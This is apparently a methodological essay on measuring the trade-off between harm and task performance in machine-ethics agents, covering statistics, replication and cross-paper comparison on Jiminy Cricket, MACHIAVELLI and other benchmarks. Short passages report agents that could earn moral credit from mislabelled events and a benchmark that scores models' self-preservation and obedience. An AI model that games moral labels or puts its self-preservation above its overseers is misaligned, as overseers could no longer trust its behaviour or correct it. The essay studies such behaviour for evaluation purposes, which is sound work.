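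An operator who has to keep harm below a limit should compare scores at a fixed level of harm, while one who needs a minimum level of competence should compare harm at a fixed score. Researchers should choose the level before they see the test results, because if the two curves cross, they could pick a level that favours either method. They should use validation data to find the settings that reach this level, then report any remaining mismatch on the test data. The comparison of the per-episode agent with the Lagrangian in Craftax, at nearly equal returns, is a good example of a matched comparison.

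If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the useful result is the range in which each one is better. Sometimes a method has no setting in the range that matters. The conscience's single published setting, for example, exceeds a limit of 98 violations, so no matched comparison with shaping is possible at that limit.

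## Showing uncertainty and making the result repeatable

A point on a trade-off curve is one of many results the same method could have produced. If researchers trained the agent again, tested it in other games or asked other people to label the actions, the point would move. Readers need to know roughly how far, and to have enough material to check the result.

### Five sources of variation

| Source | What changes | How to measure it |
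|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The agent learns from a different random history of play | Train several times |
| Episodes | A trained agent makes different random choices | Play many episodes |
| Games | The intervention works better in some games than in others | Compare results game by game |
| Annotators | Other people label different actions as harmful | Rescore the same episodes with their labels |
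| Settings | Another threshold or penalty gives another result | Report every setting tried |

Training seeds strongly affect results in reinforcement learning. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues, which found that seemingly different algorithms may perform no differently once researchers account for chance.

For an average over G games, with S seeds per game and E episodes per seed, the first three sources combine as follows:

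variance = σ²_game / G + σ²_seed / (G·S) + σ²_episode / (G·S·E)

Each σ is the standard deviation that one source adds to the measured difference between two agents. The square root of the variance is the standard error of the average difference. Suppose σ is 2 for games, 1 for seeds and 3 for episodes. With 25 games, one seed and 50 episodes, the standard error is 0.46. If only one of these numbers changes, the standard error falls only to 0.45 with 500 episodes, but to 0.41 with five seeds and 0.32 with 50 games.

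A researcher who only wants to compare the agents on these 25 games can drop the first term. The standard error is then 0.22 with one seed and 0.10 with five, so extra seeds become much more valuable.

Labels need a separate check because changing them affects every game at once. Hendrycks and colleagues had two annotators label the same 42 scenarios from three games. They always agreed on the broad category and agreed on severity 95% of the time, far more than crowdworkers did. This shows that trained people can apply the rubric consistently, even if others reject some of the resulting labels.

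Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that anyone who tunes a method's settings on the moral labels do so on five games, *Zork I*, *Stationfall*, *Enchanter*, *Suspect* and *Sherlock*. Leaving these games out of the final results would have changed their own results very little. In the other 20 games, CMPS reduces harm by 40% and lowers completion by 0.05 points, almost the same as in all 25.

### What a "±" can mean

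Suppose three seeds give returns of 33, 34 and 35. The standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.58, and a 95% confidence interval extends 2.48 to each side of the average. The same results could therefore be reported as "34 ± 1", "34 ± 0.58" or "34 ± 2.48". With five seeds and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would be half as wide, at ±1.24.

Machine ethics papers also calculate spread over different things. The ±4.0 that Mujtaba and colleagues give for total violations is the spread across agents steered on different attributes, so retraining the same agents might change the total by much more or much less than 4. The Craftax intervals cover three seeds. Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained GALAD with five seeds and report a standard deviation of at most 0.1 for every agent's overall result.

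Even "seed" is ambiguous, because a seed may control only part of an experiment. Ahmed and colleagues test the stability of their benchmark with four seeds, but these only control which people from a data set enter the test. In GALAD, the command generator learns which commands to avoid before reinforcement learning starts, and the paper doesn't mention training a new generator for each seed. If all five runs shared one generator, the standard deviation leaves out random variation from the generator's training. The caption should therefore state what the "±" measures, how many values it is based on and which steps the researchers repeated to get them.

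### How much two games contribute

In Jiminy Cricket, *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for 52% of the total reduction in harm when CMPS replaces CALM. The table shows how the average changes without these two games (calculated from the per-game results).

| Games included | CALM's harm | CMPS's harm | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 3.13 | 1.90 | 1.23 (39%) |
| Without *Starcross* and *Moonmist* | 2.53 | 1.88 | 0.64 (26%) |
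| Without the two largest falls and the two largest rises | 2.56 | 1.81 | 0.75 (29%) |

The second row is a harsh test, because any method looks worse without its two greatest successes. The third row is fairer, since it also removes the two games in which CMPS did worst, *Cutthroats* and *Seastalker*. The median reduction for a single game is also 29%, so a reader should expect a reduction of a bit less than 30% in a typical game.

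The 39% still correctly describes the average harm over these games. CALM does about twice as much harm as random play in both *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and these may be the kind of game in which an agent needs a conscience. But the extra harm could also come from a few unlucky training runs in which the agent got stuck repeating a harmful command, and we can't tell from the published averages which explanation is right.

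Completion is even more sensitive to the choice of games. A later version of the paper replaces *Sherlock* with *Suspended* in its main results and moves the old table to an appendix. CMPS lost 2.10 points of completion in *Sherlock* but gains 0.28 in *Suspended*, so swapping this one game turns its average loss of 0.04 points into a gain of 0.05. Both averages are so small that their signs are almost meaningless.

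Both versions miscount the games with less harm. The first gives 23 instead of 22, and the later version's text gives 22 although its table shows 21. Anyone who cites the paper should therefore say which version they used.

### Intervals for both measures

Bootstrapping, which Cruz and Hardt used for their fairness curves, can turn the per-game results into intervals for both measures:

1. For each game, subtract the old agent's harm and completion from the new agent's.
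2. Draw 25 games with replacement and average the two differences over them.
3. Repeat the draw thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the averages for each measure.

About one sample in eight will contain neither *Starcross* nor *Moonmist*, while others will contain one of them several times, so the averages for harm will vary widely. If the researcher takes both measures from the same samples, they can also plot the averages as a cloud around the point on the trade-off curve, which shows whether harm and completion tend to rise and fall together.

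The standard formula gives similar information without a computer. For CMPS, the 95% interval is 0.32 to 2.14 points for the fall in harm and −0.44 to +0.35 for the change in completion. Without *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, the interval for the fall in harm is 0.28 to 1.01. The estimate is about half as large, but the lower end of the interval is almost the same. The evidence that CMPS reduces harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of reduction.

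Step 1 is important because games differ in difficulty. CALM completes 12.19% of *Zork III* and 0.31% of *Stationfall*, and CMPS has similar highs and lows. If a researcher ignored the pairing between the two lists of 25 numbers, the interval for completion would be about −1.8 to +1.7, more than four times as wide.

If each game has several seeds, the researcher can resample games first and then seeds within each sampled game. To make a claim about these 25 games alone, they would keep every game and resample only the seeds. Related games should stay together, since *Enchanter*, *Sorcerer* and *Spellbreaker* are a trilogy and may share quirks. Related test cases for language models should stay together too. Chen and Shen's 29,568 test cases on values come from only 264 scenes, so resampling individual cases would make the results look far more certain than they are.

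GALAD's results show how much the answer depends on what is resampled. If every standard deviation were at its stated maximum of 0.1, a 95% interval over seeds for the difference between two agents would be about ±0.15. GALAD does 0.22 points less harm than CMPS, which is clearly outside that range, and completes 0.14 percentage points more than CMPS+, which is just inside it. Over games, the intervals are wider:

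| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval over games |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm than CMPS | 0.22 | −0.07 to +0.51 |
| Less harm than CMPS+ | 0.90 | +0.43 to +1.37 |
| More completion than CMPS+ | 0.13 | −0.16 to +0.42 |

(The last average is 0.13 rather than 0.14 because it comes from the per-game figures.) GALAD completes more than CMPS+ in 12 games, less in 12 and the same in one. Its higher average completion again depends on *Moonmist* and *Starcross*. Without them, its average is 0.03 points lower than that of CMPS+. So GALAD would probably also do much less harm than CMPS+ in similar games, but there is little reason to expect the 4% gain in completion there.

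None of these intervals covers errors that affect all games together. CMPS uses one morality classifier with one threshold for every game. Retraining the classifier could raise or lower harm in all of them at once, and the researcher would have to retrain it several times to measure the effect.

### Re-running, re-implementing and testing elsewhere

Repeating a study can mean quite different things. Ahmed and colleagues use a scheme by Pineau and colleagues with four categories, which for text games would look like this:

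| | Same games and labels | Different games or labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Same code** | Re-run ("reproducible") | Old code in a new setting ("replicable") |
| **New code** | Re-implementation ("robust") | New code in a new setting ("generalizable") |

If a re-run fails, the original result may have been due to chance, or the original instructions may be incomplete. If the re-run succeeds but a re-implementation fails, the result probably depends on a detail of the original program. A failure in a new setting may just mean that the claim is narrower than people thought.

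Such details can matter more than the effect under study. When the game rejects a command, the original CALM picks another at random. Hendrycks and colleagues made it try the command with the highest Q-value instead. With this and other small changes, the score in *Zork I* rose from 28.55 to 31.31 points. That increase is about 0.8% of the game's 350 points, or about twenty times the average loss of completion they report for CMPS. Anyone who implemented CALM from its original description would therefore test a slightly different agent.

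Few independent checks of machine ethics results seem to exist. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology check CMPS, and the GALAD paper partially re-runs it, but none of the three repeats the whole comparison with CALM.

The theses test the idea in a new setting. They came out of a five-student project to replace the single moral score with five values from moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The students first looked for a model that could score commands on these values. Timmerman (2023), also titled *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, reports that the better of two candidates detected only 10 of the 465 morally relevant actions in the walkthroughs. The students then labelled one game, *Suspect*, by hand and gave the agent these labels directly, so both theses study an oracle.

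Boudier (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, varied the weight of the moral score to find the best value. Above a weight of about 45, the agent took almost no labelled actions, good or bad. Completion varied with no clear relation to the weight. Boudier concludes that moral behaviour need not lower performance, but also suspects that the agent can't judge which actions lead to progress. This doubt seems justified, because average progress in a trial with three agents ranged from only 0.5% to 2%, so there was hardly any performance to lose.

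Timmerman found that the result depends on how the agent turns values into actions. When agents always took the highest-valued action, those that considered only care or only purity had the lowest harm per unit of progress. When agents sampled actions according to their probabilities, as CMPS does, the agent with no moral score did best.

This apparent failure to replicate CMPS is better evidence that a weak penalty can fail than that a strong one does. Timmerman subtracts at most 1 from an action's value, which cuts its odds against an unflagged action by up to 63%. CMPS subtracts 10, which cuts them by more than 99.99%. The thesis also covers one game and uses 10,000 training steps instead of 15,000.

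### Baseline figures carried over from another paper

The GALAD paper contains a better check on CMPS, but also a problem. Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe running each experiment with five seeds, yet their completion figures for CALM equal those of Hendrycks and colleagues to two decimals in all 24 games that the first Jiminy Cricket table shares with theirs. The later version of the Jiminy Cricket paper covers the same 25 games as the GALAD paper, and the completion figures for CALM match in all 25. CALM's harm scores, which include severity, also match in every game, as do both measures for NAIL, for a total of 100 identical figures.

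CMPS was retrained, and its harm score differs between the two papers in all 25 games. Its completion is the same only in *Infidel*, where nearly every agent scores 0.38%. Five new training runs of CALM would be very unlikely to reproduce the old averages exactly, so the figures for CALM and NAIL very probably come from the earlier experiments.

Reusing figures can be reasonable when the set-up is the same, and it saves a lot of computing time. But readers need to know about it, because the "five runs" in the table's caption, and any significance test that relies on them, may not apply to CALM. Reused figures also repeat any luck in the original runs. CALM's harm of 10.76 in *Starcross* appears in both papers, so a reader may count it as two independent findings when it is probably one.

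It is also puzzling that CMPS+ has the same completion as CALM in seven games, including the last five in the table, since it has a different command generator and a moral penalty. The paper doesn't explain this. The matching figures make little difference to the comparison with GALAD, which leads CMPS+ by 0.13 points with six of these games (all but *Infidel*) and 0.16 without them.

The new runs of CMPS are a useful partial replication by another team:

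| CMPS | Hendrycks and colleagues, later version | Ammanabrolu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, with severity | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Completion (%) | 3.53 | 3.39 |

The averages agree well, which supports the claim about harm. Completion differs by 0.14 points, as much as GALAD's lead over CMPS+, so new training runs could easily produce a lead of that size.

Results for individual games are much less stable. In *Hitchhiker*, CMPS completes 9.81% in one paper and 7.21% in the other, which is more than CALM's 7.94% in the first paper but less in the second. In *Cutthroats*, CMPS does more harm than CALM in the first paper (2.39 against 1.76) and less in the second (1.56). One run per game and starting point is therefore not enough to support conclusions about single games.

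Authors can avoid the confusion by marking each baseline as re-run or as taken from a named version of a paper. If they can't re-run everything, they can start with the games that matter most. Training CALM again in *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, with five starting points and five seeds each, would take 50 runs. Hendrycks and colleagues needed about four hours for one run of *Zork I*, so the check might take 200 hours on one machine. It would show whether half of CMPS's average gain comes from a difference that persists across runs or from a few bad runs.

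### Checking claims and sizes of effect

Ahmed and colleagues provide a protocol that machine ethics could adapt. Their field is algorithmic recourse, which covers methods that tell people what to change to get a different decision from a model, for instance after it has refused them a loan. They collected 27 methods and took each through three steps:

1. Classify the attempt by whether the original code and data are available.
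2. List the paper's main claims, run experiments that bear on them, and mark each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified. Mathematical proofs stay unverified because an experiment can't check them.
3. Compare individual figures with the originals. A figure passes if it is within 15%.

They also calculate a coefficient of variation for the original and the new figure:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) · s / |m|

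Here n is the number of values, m their mean and s their standard deviation. For one method, the original distance was 0.093 and the new one 0.068. The mean is 0.0805 and the standard deviation 0.0177, so CV* is 1.125 × 0.0177 / 0.0805, or about 0.25. The new distance is 27% lower than the original, so it fails the 15% test.

For the 15 methods with published counts, 517 of 725 figures passed, or 71%. Only three of the 27 methods had all their empirical claims verified. Most of the others were labelled "partially verified". The counts are more informative than this label, which covers one method that passed on 170 of 198 figures, another that passed on one of four, and some that had no original figures to compare.

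If we apply the 15% test to the two sets of CMPS results, both averages pass, with differences of 1% for harm and 4% for completion, but only 29 of the 50 per-game figures do. A replication report should therefore state in advance whether it will judge a claim by averages or by single games. The test also works badly for values near zero. In *Starcross*, completion changed from −0.16% to −0.06%, which fails by a wide margin although the difference is trivial.

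For claims about trade-offs, the bigger weakness is that the test checks each score separately. If a re-run finds 15% less harm for CALM and 15% more for CMPS, both scores pass, but the reduction in harm shrinks from 39% to 18%. If completion rises by 15% for CALM and falls by 15% for CMPS, both scores pass again, but the loss of completion grows from 0.04 points to 1.14. The replication has to compare the differences between the agents, because the paper's claims are about those differences.

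Two studies with independent runs agree, within chance, if

|d₁ − d₂| ≤ 1.96 · √(se₁² + se₂²),

where d is the measured difference between the agents in each study and se its standard error. This can be too lenient when the studies are small. If the original finds a reduction of 1.2 points and the re-run finds 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.3, the limit is 0.83 and the studies "agree", although the second effect is half the size of the first. The report should give both estimates with their intervals and leave the word "replicated" for cases where the new interval is also narrow enough to be informative.

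A replication of the CMPS result would need new runs of both CMPS and CALM. It could check three claims: that CMPS does less harm than CALM, that the reduction is about 1.2 points, and that completion falls by less than a limit set in advance. The third check would use a non-inferiority test.

### What to release

| Release | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| A log of every episode | Recalculate any measure and interval |
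| All settings tried, with their results | See how far the choice of setting improved the headline |
| Seeds, and what each one controls | Repeat runs and tell which randomness the "±" covers |
| Weights of agents and classifiers | Test them in new games or with new labels |
| Evaluation code and labels, with version numbers | Score new agents in the same way |
| Software versions and hardware | Find the cause when a re-run differs |

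Seeds alone don't guarantee identical results. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the order in which parts of a program run changes the random numbers each part receives, and that different processors and library versions can round calculations differently. They reset the seed separately for each part of their framework, which fixes the ordering problem but not the rounding differences.

The episode log is probably the most valuable item. Each row should list the agent, game, starting point, seed, number of actions, score before and after, and every moral label triggered, with its severity. Readers could then leave out severity, weight killings more heavily or calculate a worst-decile mean without training any agents. Authors should also settle early on whether they have permission to publish the log. Boudier kept the log files for every agent in the thesis, but planned to publish them only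 if the supervisor agreed.

Hendrycks and colleagues published their games, labels and experiment code, which is more than many papers offer and made the later studies possible. Publishing a log of the last 50 episodes from each of their 125 experiments would add only 6,250 rows per agent. Readers could then see whether CALM's harm in *Starcross* comes from all five starting points or from a single bad run.

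## Comparing results from different papers

Readers who want to know which intervention works best usually have to compare results from different papers. Jiminy Cricket is a good benchmark for testing whether such results can be combined, because several papers since 2021 have used it and some of them re-ran CMPS. If interventions can't be ranked across these papers, they probably can't be ranked across papers that use different benchmarks.

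### Six papers on one benchmark

Ammanabrolu and colleagues built moral judgement into the training of GALAD's command generator. Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, estimates the probability that each example command is bad, and the example's training weight is proportional to 1 − P(bad). A command with a 90% probability of being bad therefore counts a tenth as much as one with a probability of zero.

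*Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, Fang and colleagues) presented MorAL, an agent that learns a task policy and a moral policy and combines them when it acts. MorAL learns the moral policy by imitating episodes from its own past play. A later paper, *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024), introduced HuMAL, which learns a person's values from a small amount of feedback.

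*Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) treats moral behaviour as a constraint that the agent learns to respect. *Patronus* (Sagar) uses the five values of moral foundations theory to steer an agent, as the two earlier Delft theses did.

| Agent | Games | Harm measure | Training seeds | Base agent | Source of moral judgements | Score for CMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMPS (2021) | 25, including *Sherlock* | Sum of severities | Not in main text | CALM | Classifier trained on ETHICS | 1.90 |
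| GALAD (2022) | 25, including *Suspended* | Count without severity | 5 | CALM design, new command generator | Delphi | 1.48 |
| MorAL (2023) | "Various games" | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Extends CALM | Not in abstract | Not in abstract |
| HuMAL (2024) | "A variety of games" | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Human feedback, real and simulated | Not in abstract |
| Constrained agent (2024) | 5, shown as graphs | As in the CMPS paper | 3 | Soft actor-critic | The benchmark's own labels | None (only CMPS with oracle) |
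| Patronus | 5 | Foundations violated per 1% completed | Not stated | CALM | Labels from a language model | 0.10 |

The last column of a table comparing papers should give the same measure of the trade-off in every row, but no two papers report the same one. According to their abstracts, the MorAL and HuMAL agents both improved task performance and reduced immoral behaviour, but neither abstract gives the size of these changes. Anyone compiling the table should write "not reported" only after searching the whole paper, including its appendices.

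### How 1.90 became 1.48

The two papers with full per-game tables allow a reader to trace the change in CMPS's score step by step (calculated from those tables):

| Step | CMPS's harm |
|---|---|
| First paper, all 25 games | 1.90 |
| First paper without *Sherlock* | 1.91 |
| Same 24 games, new runs for the GALAD paper | 1.92 |
| *Suspended* added | 1.98 |
| GALAD paper's simpler measure | 1.48 |

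CMPS behaved almost identically in both papers. Swapping one game raised its score slightly, and changing the measure then lowered it by a quarter. Comparing GALAD's 1.26 with the original 1.90 for CMPS would therefore suggest that GALAD does 34% less harm, but the difference is 15% when both scores come from the GALAD paper.

The simpler measure may differ from the fuller one in more than severity. Every harmful act has a severity of at least 1, so a sum of severities can't be lower than a count of the same acts. But GALAD with an oracle scores 2.22 in *Lurking Horror* without severity and 2.10 with it, and its score in *Zork I* is also lower with severity. The main text describes the simpler score as covering harm to the agent as well as to others, while the appendix describes the fuller score as covering only harm to others. This difference could explain both results, though they could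 also be errors in the tables.

When results are averaged across games, the five agents in the main comparison rank in the same order under both measures, but the order sometimes changes in individual games. In *Suspect*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*, CMPS does less harm than GALAD by the simpler measure but more by the fuller one.

### The same name for different settings

Both papers also test an oracle version of their agent, with a penalty weight of 10. On the 24 shared games, CMPS with the oracle scores 0.14 and GALAD with the oracle scores 0.50, both with severity. In *Lurking Horror*, the scores are 0.01 and 2.10. GALAD's higher scores are surprising, because its command generator should propose fewer harmful commands. The set-ups probably differ, so a reader can't use one paper's oracle as the limit for another paper's agent.

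A difference in settings can reverse a conclusion about reward shaping. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action, which reduced CALM's harm by almost a third and left completion unchanged. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues added reward shaping to GALAD, completion fell from 3.76% to 2.45% and harm rose from 1.26 to 1.53. They conclude that reward and policy shaping create a difficult double optimisation problem.

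However, their penalty is proportional to how unacceptable an action seems, with a weight of 10. If the unacceptability score runs from 0 to 1, the largest penalty is 20 times the one in the first paper. The loss may come from the size of the penalty rather than from reward shaping itself. Counting one result for reward shaping and one against would hide this possibility.

### An agent trained on the benchmark's labels

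Hendrycks and colleagues describe their labels as "intended for evaluation only", because a real agent wouldn't get a human judgement after every action. Li and colleagues use these labels as the training signal, reduced to 1 for an immoral action and 0 for any other.

They have a good reason to be interested in learning from harm. A fixed penalty like the one in CMPS looks only at the next action. Suppose stealing a key lets the agent avoid three fights later. The penalty blocks the theft, and the agent ends up doing more harm. Li and colleagues therefore train a network M to predict future harm as well as immediate harm. They multiply its prediction by a weight λ, which they update during training in much the same way as the Lagrangian method in Craftax:

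λ ← max(0, λ + a·(M − β))

Here β is the permitted level of harm and a is the learning rate.

In *Suspect*, the constrained agent did less harm than an unconstrained one and scored equally well. In *Zork I* and *Witness*, the unconstrained agent could score higher but did more harm. These comparisons are informative because both agents use the same learning algorithm. Comparing the constrained agent with ordinary CMPS would not be informative, because CMPS has to predict which actions are immoral, while the constrained agent is given the correct labels during training.

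The right comparison is with CMPS plus the oracle. Li and colleagues run this comparison with penalties of 5 and 10, but they say they want to show how sensitive each method is to its settings, "rather than to directly compare the two methods". They find that the constrained agent depends less on the starting weight.

It is less clear that updating λ caused the difference. The learning rate is 0.0001 and training lasts at most 15,000 steps. With one update per step, λ could rise by at most 1.5 over training for each unit by which predicted harm exceeds the limit. An agent that starts with λ = 10 may well finish close to 10, in which case the difference would come from predicting future harm or from the new base agent. A plot of λ over training would show how much it changed.

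### Five games with a different verdict on CMPS

CMPS looks like a failure in Sagar's results, where it commits 0.10 violations per 1% of completion, compared with 0.09 for CALM, and completes less of the games. This seems to contradict the original finding that CMPS reduces harm by 39% with almost no loss of task performance.

Most of the disagreement about harm disappears when the papers are compared on the same games. Sagar used *Zork I*, *Zork III*, *Hitchhiker*, *Cutthroats* and *Enchanter*, but not *Starcross* or *Moonmist*, which accounted for half of the original reduction. The table compares the three papers on these five games (the first two rows are calculated from per-game results).

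| Paper | CALM completion (%) | CMPS completion (%) | Change in harm with CMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMPS (2021) | 6.24 | 6.86 | −16% |
| GALAD (2022), with severity | 6.24 | 5.78 | −25% |
| Patronus | 6.55 | 5.00 | about −15% |

The last figure is the change in violations minus good deeds, from about 2.7 to 2.3, so it isn't quite the same measure. GALAD's figures for CALM probably come from the first paper, so the top two rows aren't fully independent. Still, all three papers find a modest reduction in harm on these games. Their results for task performance differ, ranging from a gain of 0.6 percentage points to a loss of 1.6. Sagar trained for 10,000 steps instead of 15,000, which may have contributed to the difference.

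Patronus itself commits 0.03 violations per 1% of completion and completes 6.29%. But Sagar used labels from Qwen3-14B, a language model, both to steer the agent and to score it. Patronus is therefore another kind of oracle, and comparing it with CMPS, which had no access to these labels, is again unfair.

Sagar checked 150 of the labels by hand, agreed completely with 106 and considered 29 entirely wrong. Three runs of the language model produced similar labels, but the model could have made the same mistakes in each run. For example, it labelled the safety warnings in *Enchanter* as acts of care, so an agent could earn moral credit by walking towards danger. Sagar reported this problem and repeated the analysis without *Enchanter*. The agent's advantage in good deeds almost disappeared, but it still had fewer violations than CALM (0.02 against 0.06).

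The penalty is also weaker than it looks. Sagar sets the penalty's weight to 10 for consistency with CMPS, but multiplies it by the weight of each foundation, which is 0.2 in the standard version. An action that violates one foundation therefore loses 2 points of value rather than 10.

### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparisons are between agents that one team ran under the same conditions. CMPS does less harm than CALM, and GALAD does less harm than CMPS on average over its 25 games. The constrained agent does less harm than its unconstrained version in the games shown.

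The GALAD paper also tests an agent with Delphi's ratings reversed, so that the command generator learns to prefer harmful commands. Harm rises from 1.26 to 2.20 and completion falls from 3.76% to 3.49%, so the direction of the moral signal clearly matters. In MACHIAVELLI, by contrast, reversing the classifiers still lowered the reward-trained agent's total violations, which suggested that disruption explained much of the effect. Adding an agent with the same training transcripts but no moral signal to the GALAD comparison would show how much of the gap comes from GALAD behaving better and how much from the reversed agent behaving worse.

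Readers can sometimes compare agents from different papers indirectly, if each paper compares its agent with the same third agent. Medical researchers do this for drugs that never appeared in the same trial, by comparing each drug's advantage over the same placebo. The method works only if both papers measure the same thing in the same games. GALAD does 16% less harm than CMPS when severity is included, and Patronus commits 70% fewer violations per unit of progress than CMPS, but these figures aren't comparable because the two papers don't meet that condition. The paper on the constrained agent gives no basis for comparing its agent with ordinary CMPS, even indirectly.

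*Zork I* is the only game with results in all four papers that name their games. It is also one of the five games that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for tuning, so it would be a poor basis for a final ranking. These papers support ranking GALAD, CMPS and CALM in that order, from least to most average harm. They don't show where MorAL, HuMAL, the constrained agent or Patronus belongs in that ranking.

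### MACHIAVELLI

Mujtaba and colleagues tested their agents on ten of MACHIAVELLI's 30 test games. They first removed two games with more than 2,000 scenes to save training time. From the rest, they excluded any game that lacked one of the ten most common types of violation, and favoured games in which these types were frequent. This is a reasonable way to study many kinds of wrongdoing, and they report that the subset preserves the overall distribution of violations. But an average over these ten games measures something different from an average over all 30.

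Dividing each violation count by the random agent's count helps with differences in scale between games. But games still differ in how hard they are to play well without doing harm, so a random-normalised score of 106 on one set of games isn't necessarily better than 110 on another.

Mujtaba and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training new agents with Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience on the same ten games, so readers can compare that method directly with test-time shaping. Their language-model agents run on LLaMA 2 7B instead of GPT-4, so readers can infer little from those results about the agents in the original paper, even though the prompts are similar.

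### Language models under pressure

Newer tests put language models in situations where doing the right thing lowers task performance, but only some measure by how much. MoralSim (2025) has models play the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in morally charged settings. The payoffs are a natural task score, but they also depend on how the other players behave, so results from two studies are comparable only if the models faced the same opponents.

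*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls androids. The models see screenshots and dialogue, then choose what the android does. The paper reports six scores. Three, loosely based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, measure harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation, and a fourth combines them into a measure of autonomy. The other two measure how much the models' choices depend on the order of the options and how far the choices are from random guessing.

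None of the six scores measures success at a task. Obedience comes closest, but a model can obey an order and carry it out badly. The study doesn't test an intervention, so it can't show how much one improves ethical behaviour or reduces task performance. Scoring whether the android completed its mission would be a good first step, because the game already records different endings.

The names of scores can also mislead. In one scene in ABHBench, an android can get information about dangerous androids by shooting a harmless one. Shooting scores +1 for harmlessness, because the information could protect humans, and refusing, which almost all the models did every time, scores −1. The harmlessness score can thus reward a killing that many people would consider harmful. Self-preservation raises its own score but lowers the autonomy score, and higher is meant to be better for both, so adding the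 scores together would make little sense.

Even within this study, the models face different scenes, because their choices affect which scenes come next. GPT-4.1's obedience score is therefore based on 1,770 relevant decisions and o3-mini's on 5,095. A fairer comparison would also place every model in the same fixed set of scenes. The models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are from 2024 and 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about the best models in late 2026.

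Li and colleagues show that the way a dilemma is presented affects what models do. They gave each model the shooting dilemma as a short text and as a scene in the game. Nine of the 12 models shot the android in a significantly different share of runs in the two versions. GPT-4.1 mini went from shooting every time to never shooting. A score from a written dilemma therefore can't stand in for a score from a game, even if the dilemma is nominally the same.

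### Shared software, reference agents and checklists

A shared harness would prevent many of these problems. This program would start the games, enforce the step limit, record every action and calculate the scores in the same way for every agent. The Jiminy Cricket papers already share much of their code, but they changed the games and the measures. Each configuration of the harness should therefore have a version name, and a paper that uses a new measure should also report the standard one. Ammanabrolu and colleagues did this by putting the severity-weighted results in an appendix, without which readers could not have traced the fall from 1.90 to 1.48.

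Before testing a new method, a team would check that its harness works as intended by running fixed reference agents (the random agent, CALM, CMPS and CMPS with the oracle) and comparing the results with published ranges. CMPS would pass on the 24 shared games, where the two results are 1.91 and 1.92. If results differed as much as those for the oracle agents, 0.14 and 0.50, the team would look for the cause before publishing.

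A common test suite has to be small enough for people to run in full. Both five-game studies covered a fifth of the benchmark, and the MACHIAVELLI study covered a third of the test games because training took hours per game. Benchmark designers could publish an official short version, chosen to represent the full set, so that teams with little computing power at least use the same games.

Checklists can improve the benchmarks themselves. MEQA (2025) presents a framework for scoring the quality of question-and-answer benchmarks and applies it to cybersecurity benchmarks. A checklist for text games would need extra items, such as whether all agents face the same choices and whether the game rewards getting stuck. A high quality score for the benchmark wouldn't guarantee a good study, because researchers can still pick five convenient games or train on the test labels.

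Systematic reviews of benchmark validity examine whether a score measures what its name suggests. For ABHBench's harmlessness score, that matters more than how precise the calculation is. Such reviews would be most useful if they also collected episode logs and rescored them with one measure, instead of copying averages that aren't comparable.

### Objections to a common standard

The most serious objection to a common test is that researchers will tune their methods to it. If thirty teams each try ten ideas on the same 25 games, they will find some that work only on those games. Language models' training data may also include descriptions of the games. Li and colleagues tested for this by replacing the character names in a written version of the shooting dilemma, and found no consistent change in the models' choices. This is mildly reassuring, although a model could recognise the plot without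 the names.

Keeping some games secret and replacing them from time to time is a better response to tuning than letting each team pick its own. A team that picks its own games can tune to them just as easily, and readers will find the tuning harder to notice.

Another objection is that standard tests ignore context. An agent that behaves well in a 1980s adventure game may not behave well in a hospital, and the difference between written dilemmas and game scenes supports this worry. But a hospital could use a standard test to decide which agents are worth trying, and then require its own trial.

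People also disagree about values, so any standard measure of harm will favour some people's values over others'. Sagar's agents, for example, have liberal, moderate and conservative profiles that weight the five foundations differently, and HuMAL learns the values of individuals. But if each paper scores its agents by different values, a better score may only reflect an easier standard.

The best solution is to publish episode logs in a standard format and let readers choose how to weight the events. Two people can disagree about whether the agent was right to shoot the android and still agree that it did. They may also disagree about which events to log, but adding a missing type of event is much easier than reinterpreting a single total.

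### A one-page reporting record

The record below lists what a reader needs to compare a result with others. It describes test-time shaping by Mujtaba and colleagues, who report their work in more detail than most. "Gap" marks an item that the paper's main text leaves unclear.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | At α = 0.5, violations fall by 62 points and power-seeking by 67.3, relative to the reward-trained agent |
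| Benchmark and games | MACHIAVELLI, 10 of 30 test games, named in the appendix |
| Choice of games | By frequency and coverage of ten types of violation; games with over 2,000 scenes excluded |
| Base agent | Q-learning agent, trained separately for each game for 50,000 steps |
| Intervention | Mixes a classifier's preferences into the agent's choices at test time |
| Source of moral judgements | Classifiers trained on labels from other games in the benchmark |
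| Labels used for scoring | The benchmark's expert annotations |
| Harm measure | Violations, power and disutility as a percentage of random play; no severity weights |
| Task measure | Percentage of available points, and achievements. **Gap:** score of a skilled human who avoids harm |
| Comparison agents | Random, reward-trained, training-time conscience, two prompted language models, oracle |
| Origin of comparison results | New runs on the same ten games; LLaMA 2 7B replaces GPT-4 |
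| Settings tried | Several values of α. **Gap:** reason for choosing 0.5 for the main claim |
| Choice of actions | Shaped agent uses mixed probabilities. **Gap:** whether the reward-trained agent samples or always takes its best action |
| Training runs | One agent per game. **Gap:** variation between training runs |
| Test episodes | Ten per agent, with seeds. **Gap:** maximum length of an episode |
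| Harm before and after | 162.05 and 100.1 (random play: 100) |
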